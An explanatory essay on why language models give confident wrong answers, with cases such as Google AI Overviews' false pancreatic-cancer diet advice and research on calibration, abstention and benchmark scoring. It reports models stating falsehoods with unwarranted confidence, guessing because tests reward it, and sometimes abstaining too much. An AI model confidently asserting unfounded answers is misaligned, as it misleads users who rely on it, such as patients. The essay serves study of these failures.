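# Unreliable Answers from Language Models: A General Flaw, or a Matter of Knowing the Tool?

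## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the summaries at the top of many web searches. They answer most questions well and some badly, both in the same confident prose. People who accept this draw different conclusions. Some hold the learn-the-tool view that users should find out where each model is competent and rely on it only there. Others hold the structural view that confident, fluent errors are a hazard of the product itself and that user skill cannot adequately correct them.

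One such error came from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above ordinary search results. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that an Overview had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what specialists recommend. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that a patient who followed it might not stay well enough for treatment, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Google replied that many of the newspaper's examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to well-known sources and recommended seeking expert advice. The complaint about screenshots is partly fair, since cropping can hide a qualification, but Google's reported reply did not defend the advice about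 fat. A patient would have had little reason to doubt that advice, since doctors tell people with many other conditions to eat less fat.

### What the terms mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Kyle Kingsbury, a programmer who writes as aphyr, compares the basic operation, predicting a statistically likely continuation of a string of text, to a phone's autocomplete. The model produces some output for every input, so it still answers a question that lies outside what it has learned unless further training has taught it to reply "I don't know". Search products such as AI Overviews also give the model web pages to draw on, but the model still writes the summary and can misread the pages.

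A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare it to a student's guess in a hard exam, a plausible but wrong answer given when the student should have admitted uncertainty. At a conference, Kingsbury watched a speaker present a quotation and an article under Kingsbury's name. Neither existed; an LLM had supplied the speaker with both. The definition also covers advice that a model garbles from a real web page.

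Five more terms are easiest to see in one invented example. Suppose that someone puts 100 questions to a model.

- *Abstention* is a model declining to answer, or replying that it does not know. If the model does this on 10 of the 100 questions, its abstention rate is 10%.
- *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. If 81 of the 90 remaining answers are right, accuracy is 90% of the answers given, though only 81% of the questions asked.
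- *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. If the model attaches "90% sure" to all 90 answers, it is perfectly calibrated, because 81 of 90 is 90%.
- *Discrimination* is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the average level. A model that put 70% on each of the 81 right answers and 60% on each of the 9 wrong ones would discriminate perfectly.
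- *Over-reliance* is a user's acceptance of a wrong answer that the user could have rejected. If a quick search would expose all 9 errors and the user accepts 6 of them anyway, the rate is 6 in 9.

A model can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse, and the difference affects what a user can do with its answers. The perfectly calibrated model above has no discrimination. It gives "90% sure" for every answer, so its user knows that about nine are wrong but not which ones. The model with perfect discrimination is badly calibrated, since its confidence averages 69% while it is right 90% of the time, but its user could sort the answers by confidence and throw out the bottom nine.

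Both sides of the dispute want users to reach calibrated trust, which means relying on a model as much as its accuracy on the question at hand warrants. An overall accuracy score is a poor guide to how much that is. A model that is right 90% of the time on average might be right 99% of the time about capital cities and 60% of the time about drug doses, and someone asking about a dose needs the second number. A model's accuracy on a given kind of question is called its domain competence.

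### Learning what the tools are good at

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, gave the best-known statement of the learn-the-tool view in a BBC interview in November 2025. Asked whether Google's model, Gemini, was always accurate, he answered that these models work by predicting what comes next and are prone to errors. He said this is why people also use Google Search. But the models can help with creative writing, he added, so "you have to learn to use these tools for what they're good at". When the interviewer suggested that investment in AI had made information less reliable, Pichai conceded that this would be true for anyone who relied on such systems alone, and pointed to journalism, teachers and doctors as other sources.

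Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Says Information Ecosystem Is Richer Than AI*, which prints the exchange at length, complains that posts and articles reduced it to a warning against blind trust. Holyrood's *Don’t ‘blindly trust’ AI, says Google boss* has such a headline, though its text mentions Pichai's advice to use a range of sources. The complaint is partly fair, because Pichai was describing a division of labour in which models do some jobs and other sources supply the facts.

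The weak point in Pichai's distinction is that he sent people who want facts to Google Search, where they may find another model's answer at the top of the page. The advice about pancreatic cancer appeared there. A week before reports of the interview, BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) objected that AI summaries turn search engines from tools of discovery into "voices of authority".

IMA's *Sundar Pichai’s interview with the BBC reveals AI’s true worth* (2025) treated the interview as an admission that Google's tools cannot be taken at face value. It also accused Google of contradicting what it had said when the UK government gave it "strategic market status", a designation under competition law. That accusation concerns Google's candour, not whether its advice to users was good. US Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) came closer to the substance in a letter to Pichai dated 19 November, though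 she was responding to Google's defence of Gemma rather than to the interview. Gemma, a smaller model, had produced defamatory statements, which Google had called unavoidable hallucinations "inherent" to all language models. Blackburn rejected this defence and called the episode a catastrophic failure of oversight.

Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about language models for years, holds a more demanding version of the view. In *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, Willison (2025) says that using models to write code is "difficult and unintuitive" and that anyone who calls it easy is misleading people, probably without meaning to. His advice includes facts that a user can look up, such as a model's training cut-off, the date after which its developers collected no more text. If a programming library changed substantially after that date, a model working from its training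 data alone will have no information about the change, and a user who knows the date can anticipate the error. Other parts of the skill take practice. Willison recommends keeping notes on tasks that a model fails, both as lessons and as tests for the next model.

In a later post, Willison (2025) compares an LLM to a "lossy encyclopedia" that has compressed a huge number of facts and lost detail. He says users need to develop a sense of how detailed a question can be before the losses matter. For example, he would not expect a model to contain the specific facts needed to write a starter project for a particular microcontroller and display, so he would give it a working example to adapt. In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who likened the belief that LLMs take no skill to saying that managers have nothing to learn because their employees do what they are told.

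None of this assumes that the models are reliable. In *We need to do a lot better than outsourcing AI education*, Belshaw quotes Willison, who describes the key skill as working with technology that is "both inherently unreliable and incredibly powerful" and calls that skill "decidedly non-obvious". So the most experienced advocate of learning the tool accepts the critics' main premise. Willison also describes the learning as a serious effort, even though he had been programming for about thirty years and works in a field where he can run the output to test it. That is awkward for Pichai, whose AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users by his own count.

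### A hazard in the product

The strongest academic statement of the structural view is a 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 and had people judge their answers. They concluded that "relying on human oversight for these systems is a hazard", especially where the truth is critical. In the press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert said that user supervision "is not the solution", because people rely on the models too much and, at every level of difficulty, fail to recognise wrong answers.

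They think the hazard comes from how companies have built the product, and they propose changing the design. They want developers to train models on data about what people find difficult and which errors people miss, and to aim for models that decline to answer as often as they should, not as rarely as possible. They also suggest that the failures may have arisen because developers were aiming for high benchmark scores and an appearance of diligence, and they wonder whether it "could all be different".

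Gary Smith, an economist and long-standing critic of data mining, goes further in Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models*, arguing that LLMs are "inherently unreliable". He says they find statistical patterns in words without knowing how the words relate to the world, so they cannot tell true statements from false ones, and more data or computing power will not change that. His examples include a court filing that cited non-existent cases and an airline chatbot that misstated its airline's fares policy. These examples show that serious failures happen, but not how often, and a reader could accept them all and still think that a careful user would do well.

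Smith uses the word "inherent" as an accusation. Google used it as a defence, and Blackburn, a critic, rejected it for that reason. The mathematical results do not settle who is right. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues shows that no LLM can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof puts the minimum error rate above zero but does not establish how far above. An error rate of one in a million would be consistent with it, and few users would worry about that.

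The two positions are older than the current products, and at least one early account held both. In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote about it on the blog now called AI as Normal Technology. They accepted what would become the structural premise, that ChatGPT always sounded convincing and "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer." They expected the problem to grow, because the ability to sound convincing was improving as fast as the answers were. They also accepted the other premise, and named three kinds of task for which the models were already useful: those with answers that are easy to check, those where truth does not matter, and those like translation, where the training text itself holds a source of truth. They doubted that people would soon use chatbots in place of search. That forecast has held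 up poorly, and people now use the models to search for answers to many of the questions that Narayanan and Kapoor would have kept away from them.

### Four claims that the dispute runs together

People who say that language models are unreliable may mean any of four things:

1. Models err often.
2. Their errors are hard to predict.
3. Nothing in the text marks the errors.
4. Users do not correct the errors.

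Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. The best-known figure concerns the first. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the AI start-up Oumi, in an analysis for the New York Times, found AI Overviews accurate about 90% of the time. Google disputes the finding. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) multiplies a 10% error rate by more than five trillion searches a year, which comes to roughly 16,000 wrong answers a second. That is an upper bound, because many searches produce no Overview. Any mass medium would yield a number of this sort, and it doesn't measure how many of the wrong answers anybody believed.

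A rough piece of bookkeeping shows how the claims combine. Let $N$ be the number of questions a person might put to a model and $e$ the share that it would answer wrongly. Of those wrong answers, let $p$ be the share that the user avoids by knowing not to ask. Of the rest, let $n$ be the share that the user notices from the text alone, and of what is then left, let $c$ be the share that the user catches by checking elsewhere. The number of wrong answers that the user ends up believing is

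$$B = N \times e \times (1-p) \times (1-n) \times (1-c).$$

Take 1,000 questions and a poor model that gets 20% of them wrong. If its user avoids 90% of the errors, notices half of those remaining and catches half of the rest by checking, then $B = 1000 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 5$. Now take a much better model, wrong only 2% of the time, with a user who can neither predict its errors nor notice them, and who never checks. Then $B = 1000 \times 0.02 = 20$. The model with a tenth of the errors leaves its user with four times as many false beliefs. (These are invented numbers, and they ignore what the first user pays in unasked questions and time spent checking.)

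The structural view can therefore hold even when the error rate is low. If $p$, $n$ and $c$ are all near zero, nearly every error gets through, however few there are. Improving one factor may also worsen another. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph describes "vigilance fatigue", in which reviewers who have to stay alert for bugs stop finding them reliably. If accuracy rose from 90% to 99% but users relaxed, so that their checking caught half of the errors instead of 95%, 1,000 questions would still leave 5 false beliefs. The catch rates in this example are only illustrative, but a developer who reports a fall in $e$ has reported only one of the four factors that determine how many false beliefs users form.

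A good reply for the defence is that many other sources are also confident and sometimes wrong. Google told the Guardian that AI Overviews are about as accurate as its featured snippets, the passages that Search lifts from web pages, and Narayanan and Kapoor had noted in 2022 that Google's older information panels were already notorious for stating falsehoods with authority. Most books also give no sign of where they are wrong. The structural view therefore needs the second, third and fourth claims to be true of language models to an unusual degree. There is some evidence that the third is. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, badly informed answers had often been easy to recognise. When people posted ChatGPT's answers there, thousands were wrong but written in the right style, so experts had to vet them. The site banned such answers within a week.

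The learn-the-tool view requires at least one of $p$, $n$ and $c$ to be high, and ordinary users have to be able to raise it. Pichai and Willison both rely on prediction (knowing what the tool is good at) and checking (comparing its output with something else, which for Willison is a test run of the code). Users can predict errors only if the errors follow a pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that the models they tested erred more on questions that people consider hard, though the models also failed on easy ones. Kingsbury doubts that anyone can tell whether an LLM suits a task without a carefully designed benchmark for that domain. Results can also vary between runs. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a task of automating medical assessments, and several that were flawless on one run failed outright on another. A user may therefore learn very little about whether a model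 is good at a job from one good result.

The person with pancreatic cancer had the same three chances to catch the error. Predicting it would have required knowing beforehand that AI Overviews are weak on diet in this disease. Noticing it would have required finding something wrong in a sentence that read like routine medical advice. The patient could also have checked the answer by following the links, asking a dietitian or calling a charity, but patients do that only if something makes them doubt the answer. In August 2026 Pancreatic Cancer UK tried to prompt that doubt with *AI, social media and misinformation* (Morgan, 2026), which explains to patients how to find information they can trust now that AI-generated answers appear near the top of the search page.

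## Why language models state wrong answers confidently

Developers first train a language model on text, a stage called pretraining. They then use post-training to remove faults left by pretraining and to teach the model to answer questions. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues, three of whom then worked at OpenAI, explain why models still give wrong answers after both stages. They argue that pretraining makes certain false statements statistically likely, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward a guess over "I don't know". A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April and adds an experiment on four leading models.

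### Facts that follow no pattern

Pretraining text is not labelled true or false. The model is trained only on examples of fluent writing, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. It can learn spelling and grammar this way because their rules recur millions of times, but a birthday follows no rule. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to separate cats from dogs, but even an advanced program could not learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture. A model whose training text did not include a person's birthday has still learned how birthdays are written, so it can supply a date of the right form. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, none of which is right, because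 Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

The mathematical part of the argument links producing false statements to failing to recognise them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take it. If the model gives a statement a probability above some threshold, that counts as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as a verdict of "error". The threshold is one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

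$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements among those the model generates, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of test statements it misclassifies. The ratio of valid to erroneous responses, $|V|/|E|$, is tiny when a question has many possible wrong answers. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the share of the training text that those statements make up. Standard pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero.

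To apply the formula to birthdays, suppose a model has no information about a group of people and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and every date falls just below it. The model therefore classifies every date as an error, which is wrong for the true half of the test, so it misclassifies 50%. Doubling that and subtracting 1/364 gives 99.7% ($\delta$ is zero because no date is above the threshold). If the model names dates at random, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

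The errors come from fitting a model to text that does not contain every fact. The proof holds whether or not the model works one word at a time, so comparing language models to a phone's autocomplete describes how they run but does not explain the errors.

A further theorem estimates how many such errors to expect. For facts without a pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many items in a sample appear only once, many others are probably missing from it. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The full bound subtracts small corrections, including one that depends on the sample size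 and is about 1.5 percentage points for 100 million training facts.

This supports the learn-the-tool view, since errors should be concentrated among facts that few documents mention. But users cannot see how often a fact appeared in the training text, and models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though these are usually mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network is a poor way to store this information, much as it is a poor tool for counting letters. Language models read text in chunks, not letters, and DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times out of ten. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right, so better design can remove errors of this sort.

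The theory also assumes that training text contains no errors, but real text contains many, and models can repeat them. The argument builds on a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, which, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, defines a "fact" as whatever the source of the documents contains. By that definition, a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The theorems therefore explain invented birthdays much better than they explain the AI Overview's advice about fat, which came from a product that could draw on web pages.

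### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training removes some errors, such as popular misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that others persist because of how developers score models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The researchers examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 and an answer containing hallucinations a 5 or 6.

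Their remedy is to write a confidence target $t$ into the question, and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer while "I don't know" scores zero. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the sums are these:

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
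|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 version misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version has it right.)

In the *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by putting the 4,326 short factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Most people would accept that trade, but the safeguard lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question,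 the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

It is harder to show that benchmark scoring shaped the models people use, because developers choose what to reward in training, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that the leading companies do not document those choices. The best direct evidence comes from smaller models. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for right answers raised their accuracy but eliminated abstention, leaving them with high rates of hallucination. This is what the scoring argument predicts, but it doesn't show how much of the problem in any commercial model has this cause. A paper from OpenAI that puts much of the blame on benchmarks used across the field deserves some caution on that point.

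### What models can tell about their own errors

To abstain when unsure, a model needs a usable measure of its uncertainty. Pretrained models have one in the probabilities they assign to possible answers, which tend to be well calibrated. Post-training makes this calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measured calibration error by sorting answers into bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and calibration error by 13.1 points. Formatting the exchange as a conversation, as every chatbot does, added another 2.7 points of error. Part of the cause may be the reward models used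 in post-training, which score answers in place of human raters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and others showing that these models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether right or wrong.

Their main experiment tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed each of the four options for a question in the conversation in turn, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. They then measured the model's confidence in that option in three ways: the probability it gave to the word "true", a percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Averaged over the six models, confidence was higher by 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 points respectively when the answer appeared to be the model's own. A smaller test on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points. Only one of the four options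 can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's replies, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message.

That is surprising, because other research has found that models tend to agree with their users. It also suggests that users could present a model's answer as their own and ask how likely it is to be right. Doing this improved calibration, but the researchers saw no clear separation between the confidence given to correct and to incorrect answers, so it may lower a model's confidence without showing which answers to discard. The size of the effect also calls for caution, because most of the model's "own" answers were options that the researchers had attributed to it, and the prompts for a percentage differed in wording ("your answer" in one, "the answer"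 in the other).

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026), a preregistered study, compared eleven models' stated confidence with their accuracy on six sets of questions. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, stated an average confidence of 88%, but their average accuracy was 79%. The gap varied with difficulty. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, but they were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

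Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. The test gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year margin, when the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, when the real figure was 92.0%. So the models lowered their confidence on harder questions, but by much too little.

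On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for ordinary chat models. This is encouraging, but LifeEval is a relatively easy test, because a model can work out how uncertain a lifespan is from general knowledge about mortality, whereas it can't calculate whether it has remembered an obscure date correctly. Michael and colleagues also left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them.

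Better calibration would not be enough, because a calibrated model may still be poor at discrimination, which means telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many right answers such a model must withhold to reduce its errors. Discrimination is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. Published results for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and a discrimination score of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher,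 which no published method reaches on questions that depend on knowledge.

These losses are simulated. In the *Nature* experiment, Gemini 3 Pro lost only about one in seven of its right answers to the safeguard, but about 13% of the remaining answers were wrong, well above the 5% target.

Yona and colleagues propose that models express *faithful uncertainty* instead of either answering flatly or abstaining. The wording of an answer would reflect how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of a hundred answers, and 60 are right. Abstaining on all of them loses 60 correct answers, while stating them all flatly produces 40 confident errors. Hedging them all keeps the 60 and warns the reader that each one may be wrong. The approach is attractive because the model has to match its words only to its own internal state, which is available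 to it, and not to the outside world. A blanket disclaimer would not qualify, because it gives no information about any particular answer.

The proposal faces obstacles, several of which it acknowledges. A training example that teaches a model to doubt a fact becomes misleading once the model has learned that fact. A model might also learn to hedge on superficial cues, such as a rare name, without using any internal signal of uncertainty. And the proposal defines a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a hedged error no longer counts as one even though it is just as wrong. Users then have to sort right answers from wrong ones, and how well they do this depends on how they respond to hedges. The method also doesn't address errors that a model would repeat with full confidence every time. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and see no cure for them except more knowledge.

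### How much of this is structural

Language models will always lack some answers, because some facts are missing from the available text, some questions have no answer, and some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. But a model can say it doesn't know instead of giving a false answer. Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, which refutes the strict claim. But it is too limited to replace ChatGPT, so it leaves open how well a broadly useful model can avoid hallucinating.

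If a model's internal state does not distinguish false memories from true ones, rewarding honesty cannot teach it to report the difference. Yona and colleagues conjecture that this is partly the case, and note that methods for reading truthfulness from a model's internal activity tend to fail on new kinds of questions. Other researchers believe that the information is there and that better methods will find it. If the conjecture is right, some confident errors are structural and rewarding honesty cannot fix them, though nobody has established how many.

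A large share of errors occurs because models guess when they could abstain. The *Nature* paper shows this in a small comparison using SimpleQA questions. Given the questions without further instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. When researchers told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered nearly everything, with 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. OpenAI's older o4-mini produced nearly the same result (20.6% right, 76.8% wrong) without any instruction to guess. GPT-5-mini could therefore have avoided most of its errors under that instruction by abstaining, and would have lost only 5.8 percentage points in right answers. As the structural view holds, such errors are a hazard of the product, since the developer, not the user, chose how readily the model guesses.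 But the developer can also change this. That undermines Google's defence of Gemma, because an error that a different reward would have prevented is not "inherent" in language models.

Some people who trace wrong answers to how language models are built still think the models are good for certain tasks. In *LLM Hallucinations*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said of language models that there is "no absolute requirement for them to be factual". On the same premise, Mittelstadt and two colleagues recommend using models to turn material that the user supplies from one form into another, and not as a store of knowledge.

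### What abstaining costs

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, is one of several ways researchers have tried to train models to abstain. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), trainers ask the model questions, mark its answers, and then train it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. One weakness is that, for questions the model got wrong, the training shows it the correct answer while teaching it to be unsure of that answer.

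Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which trainers score a model's own attempts and strengthen those that beat the average. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Suppose a model abstains on one attempt at a question and makes up a wrong answer on another. Right-or-wrong scoring gives both attempts zero, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under *TruthRL*'s scoring, the abstention scores higher and is strengthened. With these rewards, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 50%. Trainers can move this threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. A reward of 0.5 raises it to 75%, and −0.5 lowers it to 25%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the abstention reward gave direct control over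 the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that, after training, its model abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. The total number of right answers fell by less than 15%. The gain in accuracy is worth that loss, but the result on PopQA is still poor. Out of 100 questions, the trained model would decline 55, answer 18 correctly and answer 27 wrongly, so a user who took an answer as a sign of knowledge would be wrong more often than right.

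Training can also make a model abstain too often. According to *KARL*, a model rewarded for abstaining may fall into an "abstention trap" early on, when most of its answers are wrong and abstaining is safer, and then stop improving. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that published gains from these methods come from different data, checkers and training settings, so they do not show which method would help a particular model.

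With all of these methods, somebody still has to decide how often the model should decline to answer. Joshua Gans, an economist who helped to design an AI teaching assistant called All Day TA, argues that the best rate of hallucination is not zero. A model that could only say that the sky is blue would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. All Day TA relies heavily on the professor's material and refuses questions that seem unrelated to the course. Each refusal avoids a possible error, but too many would make the assistant worthless. Gans admits to being responsible for a promise of "no hallucinations" that once appeared on its website. Gans also disagrees with professors who suggest leaving errors in to keep students alert, and asks them why they don't adopt a textbook with known mistakes.

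The argument is sound, but it shows only that the best rate is above zero. It gives no reason to think that present rates are near it. The best rate depends on the harm of an error compared with the value of an answer, which the penalty in the scoring rule represents. A student looking up a definition and a patient asking what to eat need different thresholds, and a general chatbot lacks the information to tell them apart. With All Day TA, a professor can weigh the risk for one course and correct the material when something goes wrong.

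A user of a general product could try stating the stakes in the question. Kalai and colleagues did this in the *Nature* experiment, telling the four models in effect to answer only if they were more than 75% or 90% likely to be right. The models abstained more often, but without the safeguard of comparing two answers, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

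## Finding out which questions a model answers reliably

To rely on a model to the right degree, a user first needs to estimate how often it answers a given kind of question correctly. A user with a good estimate can take the riskiest questions elsewhere and avoid some errors. The three kinds of suitable task that Narayanan and Kapoor named in 2022 are a rough guide.

### Three kinds of suitable task

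Narayanan and Kapoor gave debugging as an example of a task that is easy to check. Once ChatGPT has pointed to a fault in a program, the programmer can look at that line and see whether the fault is there. They were less sure about having a model write new code, because looking for hidden faults might take longer than writing the code by hand. They gave writing fiction as an example of a task where truth does not matter. Translation can draw on a source of truth because many web pages exist in two languages, and a model can learn from them without being told which pages correspond.

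Finding bugs, writing short stories and translating are safe tasks for different reasons. A model may be wrong about bugs as often as about anything else, but the programmer catches the errors. Errors in a short story do no harm. Translation is the only one of the three where the model itself is likely to be right, but models are now likely to be right about much else too. Textbook knowledge, for example, appears in many documents in much the same form, and the theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts few errors about facts that recur often.

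For this reason, later models have made one of the 2022 warnings outdated. Narayanan and Kapoor thought using ChatGPT for education or health questions was a bad idea. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which scored 68.2% on medical genetics questions in an early study, about the same as the people who answered them. In February 2026, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, gave five newer models 100 multiple-choice questions, once in English and once in Turkish. The models got 97.7% of the 1,000 answers right, ranging from 95.0% for Grok 4 to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. They scored 98.4% on the half of the questions that came from a published revision book and 97.0% on the half that were new, so they had not simply memorised an answer key.

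The 23 errors fell on only 12 of the questions, and two questions accounted for 10 of them. One asked for the risk that a woman carries the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Her mother is certainly a carrier, so her own chance starts at 1/2, but she has three unaffected sons. A carrier has a 1/2 chance of an unaffected son each time and so a 1/8 chance of three in a row, while a non-carrier's sons should all be unaffected. The chance that she is a carrier is therefore

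$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac18}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac18 + \tfrac12 \times 1} = \frac19.$$

Five models each answered this question in two languages. Five of the ten attempts failed, all with the same wrong option. The other troublesome question was which human chromosome is the smallest. In older teaching the answer was chromosome 22, but sequencing has shown that chromosome 21 has fewer base pairs, the units of DNA. Again, five attempts failed, all by choosing 22.

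Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues conclude that the models' remaining weak spots are multi-step probabilistic reasoning and facts that science has revised. The warning is sensible, but it rests on very few questions, and the models succeeded in half of their attempts at each. They also had to reply with a letter from A to D, while patients' questions don't come with answer options. The researchers recommend the models as study aids for genetics students, but not for counselling patients about risk.

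The study also gives a rough idea of how many errors a user could avoid by knowing which questions the models tend to get wrong. A geneticist who did the carrier calculation without the models would have avoided 5 of the 23 errors. To avoid 5 more, the geneticist would have had to recognise that the answer to a question about the smallest chromosome had changed, even though the question looks like the easiest kind of recall.

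### How often current models are wrong

Many everyday questions fall outside all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's categories. When someone asks about a new tax rule or last week's news, the truth of the answer matters, checking it takes time, and the subject may not appear in the training text. For such questions, users need to know the model's error rates, which differ greatly between subjects and go out of date within months.

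*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests recall of specialised facts in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences. The current version dates from October 2026. Its net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. When it does answer, it is therefore wrong about 13% of the time (12 of 91).

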